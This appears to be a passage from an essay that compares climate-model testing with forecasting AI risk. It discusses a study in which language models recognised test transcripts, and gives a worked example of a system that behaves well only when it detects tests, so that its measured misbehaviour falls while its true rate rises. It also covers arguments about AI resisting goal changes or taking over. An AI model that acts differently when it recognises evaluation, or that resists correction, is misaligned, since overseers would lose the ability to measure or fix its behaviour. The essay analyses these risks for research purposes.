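If two theories both predict friendly behaviour from weak AI systems and differ only about strong ones, millions of friendly conversations with weak systems do not favour either theory. Climate scientists could not choose between models that matched the total warming so far equally well, so they looked for cases in which the models disagreed, such as the timing of the warming or the last ice age. Both sides of the AI debate could do the same by stating in advance how some measurable behaviour will change as systems become more capable. Until they do, the lack of tests is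 a good reason to doubt a very confident prediction of disaster, but it is not evidence of safety.

### A subject that can recognise a test

The climate responds to carbon dioxide in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring. Modellers may know which observations they will be judged on and tune their models to match, but this does not change how the climate behaves. An AI system may be able to detect that researchers are testing it, and if it then behaves differently, the test no longer measures what it will do in use.

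In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models about 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to judge which came from tests. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison scored 92%. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the figure measures how well they can recognize tests, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer.

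A simple calculation shows why the ability matters for a hindcast. Take the worst case, in which a system always behaves well when it recognises a test:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose an older system misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks and recognises 20% of tests as tests, while a newer one misbehaves in 2% and recognises 80%.

| | Older system | Newer system |
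|---|---|---|
| True rate of misbehaviour | 1% | 2% |
| Share of tests recognised | 20% | 80% |
| **Measured rate** | **0.8%** | **0.4%** |

Misbehaviour has doubled while the measured rate has halved. If models kept getting better at recognising tests, a forecaster who extended the measured trend could predict the next test result accurately and still be wrong about how the system behaves outside tests. The hindcast across model generations described in the previous section would not reveal the mistake, because it would check forecasts based on test results against more test results. Climate science offers little help with this problem because its methods never had to allow for a subject that could behave differently when tested.

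Yudkowsky and Soares give a broader reason for discounting good behaviour. They argue that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives because developers keep training it until it sounds friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone's good behaviour could hide bad motives. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence.

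The comparison is a fair warning against assuming the worst. But people trust the colleague partly because they have long experience of other people, whose motives usually resemble their own. They have much less experience of systems trained to make a good impression. Researchers can investigate part of the disagreement by comparing how a system behaves in tests it identifies as tests, in tests it mistakes for real work, and in records of actual use. A large difference would be the kind of specific evidence that Barnett and colleagues ask for. A small difference would be reassuring if the researchers could reliably tell which tests the system had recognised.

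### Time to correct a mistake

Climate scientists needed about 30 years to establish that Hansen's Scenario B overestimated the rate of warming. AI researchers can score some forecasts within months. In a few years they could collect more scored forecasts than climate scientists have in half a century, but the results will be useful only if people still have time to act on them.

The harm from correcting a climate projection late is fairly predictable. At the present rate of emissions, a ten-year delay adds roughly 0.2°C of warming. That is serious, but governments can still choose a different policy.

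Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a mistake with AI would be different. Before a certain point, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people try to change its goals. After that point, it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods must work the first time after it. If they are right, even many successful tests would not show that the methods will work when a failure could kill everyone.

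Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They argue that most technologies become safe because people use early versions, notice problems and fix them, and that AI systems will pass through many intermediate levels of power. Microsoft already has an intermediate level of power, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. They also argue that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and correcting faults, without first solving the problem in theory.

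Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the idea of gradual progress with a story about enslaved dragons that will turn on their captors once grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether their speed of growth matters.

The number of chances to correct a mistake depends on two periods:

rounds of correction = time from the first visible failure to the last safe moment ÷ time to find, fix and check one fault

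Developers get six rounds if the first period lasts three years and each round takes six months, but only one if AI-assisted research shortens that period to nine months. So the speed of progress matters a great deal, even if there is no sharp line.

The formula also shows that Barnett and colleagues have to assume that failures will become visible early enough to leave time for a fix, and that each fix will still work on the next system. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test would violate the first assumption. Larger models first became more resistant to prompt injection and then less, which shows that improvement at one size need not continue at the next. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that no intermediate system will fail in a way that teaches engineers what they need to know. Neither side's assumptions have been tested across a large jump in capability.

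Models released a few months apart are often similar, so a method tested on each new release may pass many times in a row without facing conditions much different from those it was designed for. A long list of such successes can look more impressive than a climate model's single test on the last ice age and still be weaker evidence that the method will work in very different conditions.

### Stand-ins for a missing record

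Scientists can test climate models against a few widely separated past climates. None closely matches the warming projected for 2100, but all of them followed the same physics, and the ice age was extreme enough to expose a faulty cloud formula. For AI, there is no past case of a system that exceeds people in every area. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, and one reader in the LessWrong thread used it to argue that people can foresee who will win without foreseeing the moves. But a chess program competes under fixed rules for a known goal. Barnett thought the comparison depended on too many unstated assumptions about what advanced AI would be like.

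Without a record, both sides rely on analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training AI systems to evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that left more descendants, yet it produced peacocks with enormous tails and humans who love ice cream, and nobody could easily have predicted either from the selection pressure. They argue that developers similarly will not get the motives they train for.

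Barnett and colleagues think learning in the human brain is a closer parallel to AI training than natural selection is. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, directly adjusts every connection in the network. Its effects should therefore be more predictable, in the way that someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

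They have identified a real difference, but direct control over a network's connections does not ensure that it will behave as intended in new conditions. Training also directly adjusted the connections in Subel and Zanna's ocean emulator, yet the emulator failed to predict the deeper ocean's long-term response to a changed climate. The upbringing example also concerns people who stay in conditions much like those they grew up in, so it does not show what they would do with powers that nobody in their culture had ever had.

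Climate scientists also disagree about their past cases, such as how much the ice age's pattern of cooling affects estimates of climate sensitivity. However, they can calculate that effect with the same physics they use for the future and adjust the estimate. Nobody can yet calculate how much the difference between evolution and gradient descent should change a forecast about AI motives. Until someone can, researchers could treat the variety among present AI systems as Stainforth and colleagues treat the variety in an ensemble of climate models. If today's systems respond to the same safety training in widely different ways, a planner should assume at least that much uncertainty about how the next one will respond.
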